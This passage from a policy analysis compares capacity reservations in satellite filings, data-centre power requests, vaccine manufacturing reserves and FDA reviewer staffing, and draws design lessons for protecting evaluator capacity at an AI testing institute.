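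The checks require evidence that is harder to fake. Under the current rules, described in ITU (2022), a government loses its rights unless it names the companies building and launching the satellite and gives a delivery period for the launch. Governments didn't find the checks sufficient at first. Several years after the original reforms, they were debating stricter checks, higher charges and penalties for unpaid fees, according to ITU's *Paper Tigers* (2002). In 2009 the ITU asked members to remove unused entries from its register and said it would enforce the removals, and 145 networks came off.

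US licensing has a related problem with old satellites. Caster, Ely and Wilwerding (2026), in *Challenges in Sustaining Space as a Resource*, report that first come, first served licensing for geostationary positions favours their operators. New entrants must put up a bond, but an existing operator can avoid this by keeping an old satellite running even if it no longer makes commercial sense. For satellites in lower orbits, US regulators instead invite everyone interested in a band to apply in the same round, so filing a few days before the others doesn't give an applicant priority.

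### Filings for 200,000 satellites

Satellites in low orbits move across the sky, so continuous coverage requires hundreds or thousands of them, which made paper filings much larger. In December 2025, Chinese organisations filed for nearly 200,000 satellites, most of them in two constellations of 96,714 each. SatNews put the total in China's filings at 244,000 by June 2026, compared with 1,300 to 1,900 Chinese satellites in operation.

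Like China, SpaceX has filed for more satellites than anyone has launched. It had 10,653 active satellites by that June. De Selding's *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network, using Kingdom of Tonga as regulatory home* reports that it filed through Tonga for a network of 29,988. A filing gives priority in negotiations over interference, but a later applicant can still launch if it finds a way to avoid disturbing the earlier network. SatNews therefore overstates the effect when it describes the Chinese filings as "spectrum squatting" that locks out Western companies. Still, the negotiations can take years, and a very large filing gives later applicants more to work around.

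Before 2019, an operator could protect its rights to an entire constellation by launching a single satellite. Governments then agreed on milestones. Once the initial seven years allowed for starting service have passed, the operator gets two more years to deploy 10 percent of its constellation, five to deploy half and seven to deploy all of it. For one of the large Chinese constellations, that means:

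| Deadline | Share required | Satellites required |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2034 | 10% | 9,671 |
| End of 2037 | 50% | 48,357 |
| End of 2039 | 100% | 96,714 |

If the operator only just met the first deadline, it would have to launch about 35 satellites a day to meet the second. SatNews reports that China's new commercial launch site on Hainan has two pads, each capable of about 16 launches a year. If each rocket carried 20 satellites, the site could launch 5,760 in nine years, or 30 percent of what the two constellations together need by the end of 2034. China could also use its other launch sites, but it needs some of its launches for other satellites.

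An operator that misses the first deadline can keep rights to ten times as many satellites as it has deployed. If it misses the second, it can keep rights to twice the number deployed, and if it misses the last, only to the number deployed. If one of the Chinese constellations has deployed 2,500 satellites by the end of 2034, its rights shrink from 96,714 satellites to 25,000. If it has deployed 5,000 three years later, they shrink again, to 10,000.

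The rule therefore limits how long an operator can exaggerate but gives it little reason to be honest at the start. An operator that expects to have 1,000 satellites in nine years can file for 10,000 and lose nothing at the first deadline. If it files for 100,000, it still ends up with rights to 10,000 and has had nine years of priority for the rest. Also charging for each satellite in the filing would make exaggeration more expensive from the first day.

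Milestones work better for satellites than for compute reserved for safety, because anyone with a telescope or radar can count satellites, but counting a lab's chips doesn't show how the lab used them. Nine years is also far too long to wait before first checking an AI reserve, since labs may have replaced their chips twice by then.

### Data centres that may never be built

Electricity companies have had the same problem with AI data centres. A developer that doesn't know where it will get power soonest can ask several utilities to connect the same project. If it wants 500 megawatts and applies in five places, the utilities together receive requests for 2,500 megawatts. Each may then plan power lines and stations that last for decades, and other customers may have to pay for them if the data centre goes elsewhere.

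AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the area around Columbus, stopped accepting new data centres there in 2023 because it couldn't supply everyone who asked. Requests for power reached more than 30,000 megawatts. In July 2025, state regulators approved special terms for new data centres above 25 megawatts. These data centres must show that they can afford the project and pay for at least 85 percent of the power capacity they sign up for, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. They must also pay an exit fee if they cancel.

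Under these terms, a developer that signs for 500 megawatts and uses only 300 pays for 425. After regulators approved the terms, requests to AEP Ohio fell by more than half, to about 13,000 megawatts. Some of the lost requests may have been for real projects whose developers went to other utilities or couldn't afford a 12-year commitment. But the utility could plan for the remaining 13,000 megawatts with more confidence, since those developers were still interested after learning what they would pay for overestimating their demand.

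Texas has tried a lighter approach. A 2025 law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for a study of their connection and to disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state. The disclosure makes duplicates within Texas easier to find but doesn't cover requests in other states, such as Ohio. The fee is also very small for a data centre that may cost more than a billion dollars. By the end of 2025, requests from large users on the main Texas grid exceeded 200 gigawatts, more than twice the highest demand the grid had ever served.

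The federal regulator's June 2026 order on grid connections could reduce some of these differences. If one region charges for speculative requests and its neighbour doesn't, applicants will tend to file them in the neighbouring region instead. A national rule on disclosing duplicate requests would help utilities count each project once, even if states kept their own payment terms.

AI evaluators could soon face duplicate requests too. A developer unsure of its release date might book three evaluators and use only one, leaving the other two idle. A cancellation charge would discourage this, but it would hurt small evaluators if compute providers applied it to them, because an evaluator often cancels only when the developer is late with the model. A power company can assume that a customer controls its own construction schedule, but in AI testing the charge should fall on whoever caused the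 delay.

### Vaccine lines kept ready

In the satellite and power cases, people reserved capacity for systems they hoped to build themselves. Health agencies instead pay manufacturers to keep capacity ready for a disease that may not have appeared yet. The agencies do not know which germ will cause the next pandemic or which type of vaccine will work against it.

In 2023 the European Commission signed contracts under a programme called EU FAB with Pfizer and several smaller manufacturers. For up to €160 million a year, the companies keep capacity available to make up to 325 million doses a year in an emergency. That is about €0.49 a year for each potential dose, and the EU would still have to pay for the vaccine. The contracts cover several vaccine technologies, so the reserve doesn't depend on any one of them succeeding.

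The fee can be worth paying even if the lines are almost never needed. Suppose a pandemic has a 2 percent chance of starting each year and would cost the EU €15 billion a week. The reserve then covers its cost if it shortens a pandemic by about four days on average. If it works only half the time, it has to shorten the pandemic by about a week when it does work. No pandemic has yet tested EU FAB, so nobody knows how reliable it is.

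The United States has tried a similar reserve, with poor results. In 2012 the government began paying Emergent BioSolutions to keep a factory in Baltimore ready to make vaccines in an emergency. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the government placed a $628 million order, largely to reserve space there and expand production. The factory was soon making the active ingredients of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines.

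In early 2021, material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, and Emergent had to throw out enough for up to 15 million doses. Regulators stopped production in April and let it resume in July. The government ended its arrangement with Emergent that November. Congressional investigators later concluded that Emergent's failures had led to the destruction of almost 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

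The government had reserved the right kind of factory years ahead, but it lacked good evidence that the factory could make two new vaccines at full speed without mixing them up. It had paid for Emergent to be available, which is easier to specify in a contract than competence. Inspectors and customers had found problems with hygiene, training and staffing in 2020, but the government had few other factories to turn to.

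A testing institute can avoid part of this problem because new AI models arrive every few weeks, so it can practise on real ones, whereas a pandemic reserve has to wait for a pandemic. A team reserved for emergencies can repeat some of its colleagues' tests to see whether it gets the same results. This uses some capacity, but it shows whether the reserve works while there is still time to fix it.

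AI testing is harder in another respect. A factory can check a vaccine batch against a known standard, and at Emergent such checks caught the contaminated batch before anyone received it. An AI testing institute may have no such standard for its tests, so if a test misses a dangerous ability, the model will look safe. A vaccine line can also often switch to a new disease without changing its basic process, while a new danger from AI may need a test that nobody knows how to write.

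### Who paid, and who checked

These reserves put the cost of idleness on very different people:

| Reserve | Who paid for idle capacity | How anyone tested the claim | What happened when users needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned orbital positions | Operators that had to work around them | Membership was enough | Few countries used theirs, and some had lost protection |
| First come, first served satellite filings | Applicants further back in the queue | Hardly at all at first, later by contracts and milestones | Real operators waited years behind paper satellites |
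| AEP Ohio's power requests | Potentially other customers, then mainly data centres | Financial checks and minimum payments, from 2025 | Too early to know |
| EU FAB | EU taxpayers | Selection of established manufacturers | No pandemic yet |
| Emergent's factory | US taxpayers | Inspections that found problems | Production started quickly, but much of it was unusable |

Charging the holder of a reservation works well when the holder expects to profit. A data-centre developer that will earn money from 500 megawatts can afford to pay for most of them, and its willingness to pay is good evidence that it means to build. A similar charge would have defeated the purpose of the orbital plan, because the countries the plan was for could not have paid to keep a position empty for 30 years.

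AI safety has both kinds of claimant. A frontier lab that asks a public institute to hold testing time for its next model can pay a deposit and lose it if the model doesn't arrive. A nonprofit that wants compute to study a danger nobody else is studying can't prove its case by outbidding a company with customers. A public body would have to pay for the nonprofit's reserve, as the EU does for its vaccine lines, and check the nonprofit's work directly, because the size of a deposit would reflect only how much money the nonprofit had.

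## Which rules let a reserve adapt without dissolving?

An institute that has paid for a reserve and checked that it works still needs rules for changing it. The rules need to be loose enough that the institute can redirect the reserve to a new danger, but tight enough that other work doesn't gradually absorb it. Each design below keeps something different fixed.

| Design | What is fixed | What can move | Who decides | How it usually fails |
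|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected minimum with a free pool above it | The minimum and its purpose | Everything above the minimum | Managers | They treat the minimum as a maximum |
| Lending with a right of recall | The owner and the notice period | Capacity the owner isn't using | The owner | Borrowers can't or won't give it back in time |
| Loss of unused reservations | The deadline and the proof of use | Whatever the holder hasn't used | Whoever checks the use | Holders waste capacity in order to keep it |
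| Preset triggers | The event and the response | The amount or purpose, once the event occurs | Whoever measures the event | People game the measure, dispute it or act on it too late |
| Scheduled review with an expiry date | All terms until that date | All terms at the review | A board or legislature | The review is too slow, or the reserve lapses |

### A protected minimum

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) plans to reserve a minimum amount of money for its drug review staff. Drug companies pay the agency fees under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). FDA and the industry have agreed on terms for 2028 to 2032, but Congress has not yet enacted them. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA would set aside enough to restore drug review staffing to its 2025 level, and could spend that money only on hiring and keeping reviewers. It would have more freedom over the rest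 of its fee income.

The set-aside protects money, but FDA still has to hire people. During the talks, FDA explained that the set-aside would count towards the legal limit on its unspent fees. If it hired too slowly, it could exceed the limit and have to lower its fees. An AI testing institute that protects a salary budget could similarly lose the money at the end of the year if it can't fill the posts.

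A minimum also doesn't restrict how managers use the free pool. If they promise all of it in January, the institute has no capacity left for unexpected demand in June. The institute should therefore keep commitments from the free pool short.

### Lending idle capacity

Computer clusters routinely lend idle capacity. Suppose a test has reserved all 100 chips in a cluster for 24 hours starting at noon, and 40 of them fall idle at 8 a.m. The scheduler can use those 40 for any job that will finish by noon, which is called backfilling. A six-hour job that arrives at 8 a.m. has to wait 28 hours, until the test ends, even though chips are idle. If the operator can interrupt jobs and resume them later, the six-hour job can start at once.

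Schedulers can also plan current and future work together. *A Data-Driven Approach to Dynamically Adjust Resource Allocation for Compute Clusters* (2018) describes an earlier system that did this and let users reserve future capacity.

*A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) explains that Borg, the cluster manager Google described in 2015, estimates how much of each task's allocation will go unused and lends that to low-priority jobs, while protecting production tasks from interruption. The lending depends on good estimates and real-time monitoring, according to *10 Observations on Google Cluster Trace + 2 Measures for Cluster Utilization Enhancement* (2015). *Container-based Cluster Orchestration Systems* (2018) notes that Borg can take back processor time by slowing a task down, but generally can't take back memory without killing the task. This matters for AI because a running model occupies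 a lot of a chip's memory.

Those accounts describe older clusters that mostly ran ordinary software. *ModelLess* (2026) estimates that the operator of 1,100 AI chips serving language models could lend 46.1 percent of the chips' time in a normal week, equivalent to 507 chips running constantly, without missing its promised response times. That figure excludes the five seconds a borrower needs to load its model and the three seconds it needs to leave. Most of the lendable time came in stretches of over an hour. But the calculation assumes that borrowers always have work ready and ignores some limits on which chips can work together, so an operator would probably lend less in practice.

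Lending is harder when the owner is a separate party who can ask for the chips back at any time. *ReclaimNet* (2026), a design for sharing chips on a university campus, reviews well-known schedulers and finds that none models an owner's recall or the deadline it creates for moving jobs elsewhere. A borrower who has to move 500 gigabytes over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second needs almost seven minutes. If ten borrowers must each move that much over the same link at once, it takes over an hour.

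An owner can avoid most of this trouble by lending only to jobs that save their progress. If borrowers save every hour, recalling 100 chips wastes about 50 chip-hours on average. Newer schedulers also plan for interruptions. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one designed for AI clusters.

People are slower to recall than chips, because an evaluator lent to a research team may be halfway through an experiment whose results the team plans to publish. The longer a loan lasts without a recall, the more the borrower will depend on it. An institute could recall a small part of each loan every few months, even when it doesn't need the evaluators' time, to check that recalls work.

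### Losing what isn't used

Satellite milestones and power deposits both discourage people from holding capacity they don't need. But emergency capacity is supposed to be idle most of the time. If an urgent test has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any quarter, the chance that none arrives for a year is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. A rule that cancelled any reserve left unused for a year would cancel this one about two times in three, even though it was working as planned.

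Forfeiture can also encourage waste. A team that will lose ten evaluator-weeks on December 31 may spend them on tests that nobody needs. The institute could instead let the team carry half of its unused weeks into the next year. If a week of work next year is worth 1, each week saved now is worth 0.5, so the team has no reason to spend it on a test worth 0.3.

FDA uses a less drastic rule for its unspent fees. The agency must raise fees if its reserve would cover less than 10 weeks of operations and lower them if it would cover more than 14, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). It expected to end the 2025 fiscal year with $299.6 million, enough for 10.28 weeks, so it made neither change. The rule lets FDA keep unspent money for years but limits how large the reserve can grow.

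In March 2026, the parties still disagreed about the reserve's range. Industry negotiators asked for 9 to 11 weeks, but the FDA would go no lower than 10 to 12 weeks because a government shutdown could coincide with a shortfall in fees (FDA, 2026).

### A formula for reviewing staff

FDA also has a formula that ties the number of drug reviewers to the work it expects. An earlier version had used past submission numbers to calculate a percentage change in fees. The current one, the capacity planning adjustment, dates from the 2021 fiscal year and uses forecasts and records of staff time:

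staff needed = sum over all categories of (forecast submissions × average hours per submission) / 2,080

The averages come from the previous three years, and 2,080 is the number of hours in a full-time year. FDA adds time for training and leave, then subtracts the staff it already has, including funded but vacant posts. Managers adjust the result, and FDA multiplies the extra posts they approve by the full cost of each one to get the increase in fees.

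For example, the FDA's main drug centre received 115 original applications in 2024 and spent about 633,000 hours on such work, or roughly 5,500 hours per application. It forecast 127 applications for 2026. At the 2024 rate, the extra 12 would need about 66,000 hours, or 32 full-time staff, not counting time for training and leave.

FDA hired the consultancy Eastern Research Group to assess the formula. Eastern Research Group's *Evaluation of FDA Resource Capacity Planning for PDUFA, BsUFA and GDUFA* (2025) gives these figures for new drugs and biological products, combined here for the two centres that review them:

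| Fiscal year | Extra staff under the formula | Extra staff managers approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 328 | 42 | 13% |
| 2022 | 235 | 85 | 36% |
| 2023 | 160 | 37 | 23% |
| 2024 | 114 | 72 | 63% |

Citeline's *PDUFA Needs More Than 300 Additional FTEs* reports that the full increase in 2021 would have cost $98.7 million, and that FDA cut it partly because it couldn't hire that many people. Pink Sheet's *US FDA User Fee Staffing* found that the agency had overruled its formula all but once. Many of these cuts may have been sensible, since fees for posts that stay empty don't speed up reviews. The main drug centre now caps the increase at its largest annual net gain in staff over the past five years.

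Eastern Research Group concluded that the forecasts of staff needs were accurate, within 10 percent of actual values every year. Its detailed results support this for new drugs but not for biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological medicines. The biosimilar forecasts were 18 percent too low in 2023 and 24 percent too low in 2024, which Eastern Research Group attributes to the small number of submissions and the lack of historical data. Managers approved no extra biosimilar staff in either year, even though these low forecasts implied 16 more in 2023 and 9 more in 2024.

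This kind of accuracy is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The audit compares forecasts with the hours staff worked, so if reviewers skip useful work for lack of time, the missing hours don't show up as an error.

An AI testing institute could use the same formula, with models in place of drug applications, but it would have more trouble relying on past averages. If each test took 20 percent longer every year, and the last three years' tests took 100, 120 and 144 hours, the average would be 121 hours but next year's test would take 173. The institute would have 30 percent too few staff even if it forecast the number of models perfectly. It would also need to budget separately for inventing new tests. FDA's formula leaves out comparable work, such as research and policy, and covers only 25 to 42 percent of the hours in these programmes.

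Another problem is that the formula counts empty posts as available staff, so a zero adjustment, like the one for 2026, doesn't show that FDA has enough reviewers. In November 2025, FDA told industry negotiators that it had so many vacancies that the formula would probably add no posts until it filled them (FDA, 2025). Counting empty posts is fair to the companies, which shouldn't pay twice for the same post.

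The industry also wanted to allow a negative adjustment if FDA became more efficient. FDA (2026) objected that when workload funding could previously fall from one year to the next, its finance staff couldn't approve using it for permanent salaries. An institute would face the same limit, so money that managers can withdraw at short notice is better suited to renting chips or paying contractors than to hiring specialists.

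### When a trigger fires too late

A trigger avoids an annual forecast but needs a measurement that people trust. Suppose a lab must double its reserve for hacking tests once a model scores 80 on a hacking benchmark. The model's true ability is 85, but each run has a random error with a standard deviation of 5, so a single run has a 16 percent chance of falling below 80. If the lab can run the benchmark four times and report the lowest score, it has a 50 percent chance of avoiding the trigger. The rule should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and use their average.

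The trigger should also specify the software used around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, a trigger set at a score of 80 would have fired for GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapted software but not with the standard setup. The AI Futures Project's plan to adjust compute shares as capability rises would need the same safeguards.

Even an undisputed trigger can come too late. Suppose the score rises by 2 points a month, testing becomes urgent at 80, and the institute needs nine months to vet and hire a team. It should start hiring when the score reaches 62. If the score then starts rising by 4 points a month, it will reach 80 in four and a half months, halfway through hiring. Starting at 44 would leave enough time even if the rate doubled. But if the rate stayed at 2 points a month, the team would be ready nine months early, and the institute would pay ten evaluators a combined 90 months of salary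 before it needed them.

The institute can do better with two triggers. If vetting takes five of the nine months, it could start vetting candidates when the score reaches 44 and hire them when it reaches 62. The team would then be ready by 80 even if progress doubled. If progress didn't double, the institute would pay salaries for only about five months before the need became urgent. Some candidates would take other jobs before being hired, so the institute should vet more people than it expects to hire.

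Triggers can also have side effects. FDA may use its fees only if it keeps up its own spending on drug review. According to Pink Sheet, staff worried that in the 2026 fiscal year the agency might have to cut other work to meet this condition. FDA has since asked for a wider margin. It also refused an industry proposal to set the capacity adjustment to zero for a year if FDA didn't make a fee change that an outside study recommended. No such study had been done before, and FDA didn't want an automatic penalty to depend on one.

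### Reviews and expiry dates

FDA's authority to collect these fees expires in September 2027 unless Congress passes a new law to continue it, according to FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. Because the whole programme comes up for renewal every five years, the parties have to reconsider parts that might otherwise continue out of habit. This time FDA proposed dropping two pilot projects, partly because companies had made little use of some pilots.

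The process is slow, however. The FDA held its first public meeting on the renewal in July 2025, 26 months before the expiry date. ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible for AI to solved in less than a third of that time, so an AI testing reserve would need reviews every few months.

The new terms include an earlier check. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) reports that FDA must publish an outside contractor's assessment of the programme by March 31, 2029. FDA must then announce whether it will adjust 2030 fees as a result, and explain why. An institute could do the same on a shorter timescale, with small quarterly changes and a full annual review.

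An expiry date favors whoever benefits if the parties fail to agree. If a lab's safety reserve returns to the general pool on December 31, a product manager who wants the chips only has to delay the renewal meeting past that date. The lab could instead let the specific uses assigned within the reserve expire, but keep the total set aside for safety. If nobody renews a block of 20 weeks for hacking tests, those weeks would become available for any safety test, but not for product work.

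### Who may override the rule

FDA's centre directors decide the managerial adjustment. Apart from rounding one figure up, they have used it only to reduce staff increases. Eastern Research Group suggested that the agency publish a short table of the factors managers considered and how each one changed the number. The table would show whether managers thought a post was unnecessary or couldn't fill it. If they couldn't fill it, the agency could still pay for recruiters.

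Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests similar checks for a company that lets an AI system allocate its limited red-teaming staff, who attack models to find their weaknesses. The system would have to explain its allocation, and a person would have to approve any "huge shifts". Caputo takes these checks from administrative law, which requires government agencies to give their true reasons for a decision rather than plausible ones they thought of later. He calls his analysis preliminary, but these duties should suit human managers too, since the law developed them for human officials.

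A rule that requires approval for huge shifts has to define "huge". If only shifts of more than 5 evaluator-weeks need approval, a manager could move 5 weeks every month and empty a reserve of 60 within a year. The limit should apply to the total moved during the year. The person who approves larger shifts shouldn't run a team that wants the capacity.

An institute may not have time to wait for approval in an emergency. It could let a manager move capacity immediately, provided the move ends after two weeks unless someone independent approves it. This would also make the person who wants the change responsible for arranging a meeting.

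### A surprise in July

In this example, with invented numbers, a testing institute has 100 evaluator-weeks for the year. It protects 60 of them, 20 each for biology, hacking and manipulation. It keeps another 25 for urgent tests, but lends them to its own researchers and can recall them at four weeks' notice. It leaves the remaining 15 uncommitted and holds them as a budget for contractors it has already vetted, so they don't expire as the months pass.

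On July 1, a developer offers a model that can run a laboratory full of robots. The institute has no test for this ability and estimates that it will need 35 evaluator-weeks before the model's release at the end of December.

| Part of the year's capacity | In January | Left on July 1 | Available for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Lent | 25 | 12 | 10 |
| Uncommitted | 15 | 15 | 15 |
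| Total | 100 | 57 | 25 |

The researchers have already used 13 of the lent weeks and will use about 2 more during the notice period, which leaves the institute 10 weeks short. If half of the recalled weeks belong to people who lack the right skills, the shortfall grows to 15 weeks.

No capability trigger applies, because nobody had thought to write one for robot laboratories. But a more general rule sends any urgent request larger than the institute's available capacity to an independent board member within a week. The board member approves moving 5 weeks each from hacking and manipulation, and records that the institute expects no major new models in either area before January. All 10 remaining weeks for biology stay protected.

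She could be wrong. If a new hacking model arrives in November and needs 10 weeks, the institute will have at most 5 weeks left for it. Reviewers could then tell from her written reasons whether she misjudged the risk or was unlucky.

If the institute had protected all 100 weeks by purpose, it would have had 50 left on July 1 and would have needed her approval to move 35 of them. If it had protected none, it would also have had 50 left, but only 10 would have been available if managers had already promised 40 to other projects.

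Timing matters as much as the split. If the same model had arrived on October 1 with the same release date, the institute could have recovered only about 4 lent weeks after the notice period, for a total of 19 with the 15 uncommitted weeks. The protected pool would have been down to 15 weeks, so even if the board member had released all of it, the institute would have been a week short and would have needed a later release date, more contractors or a smaller test.
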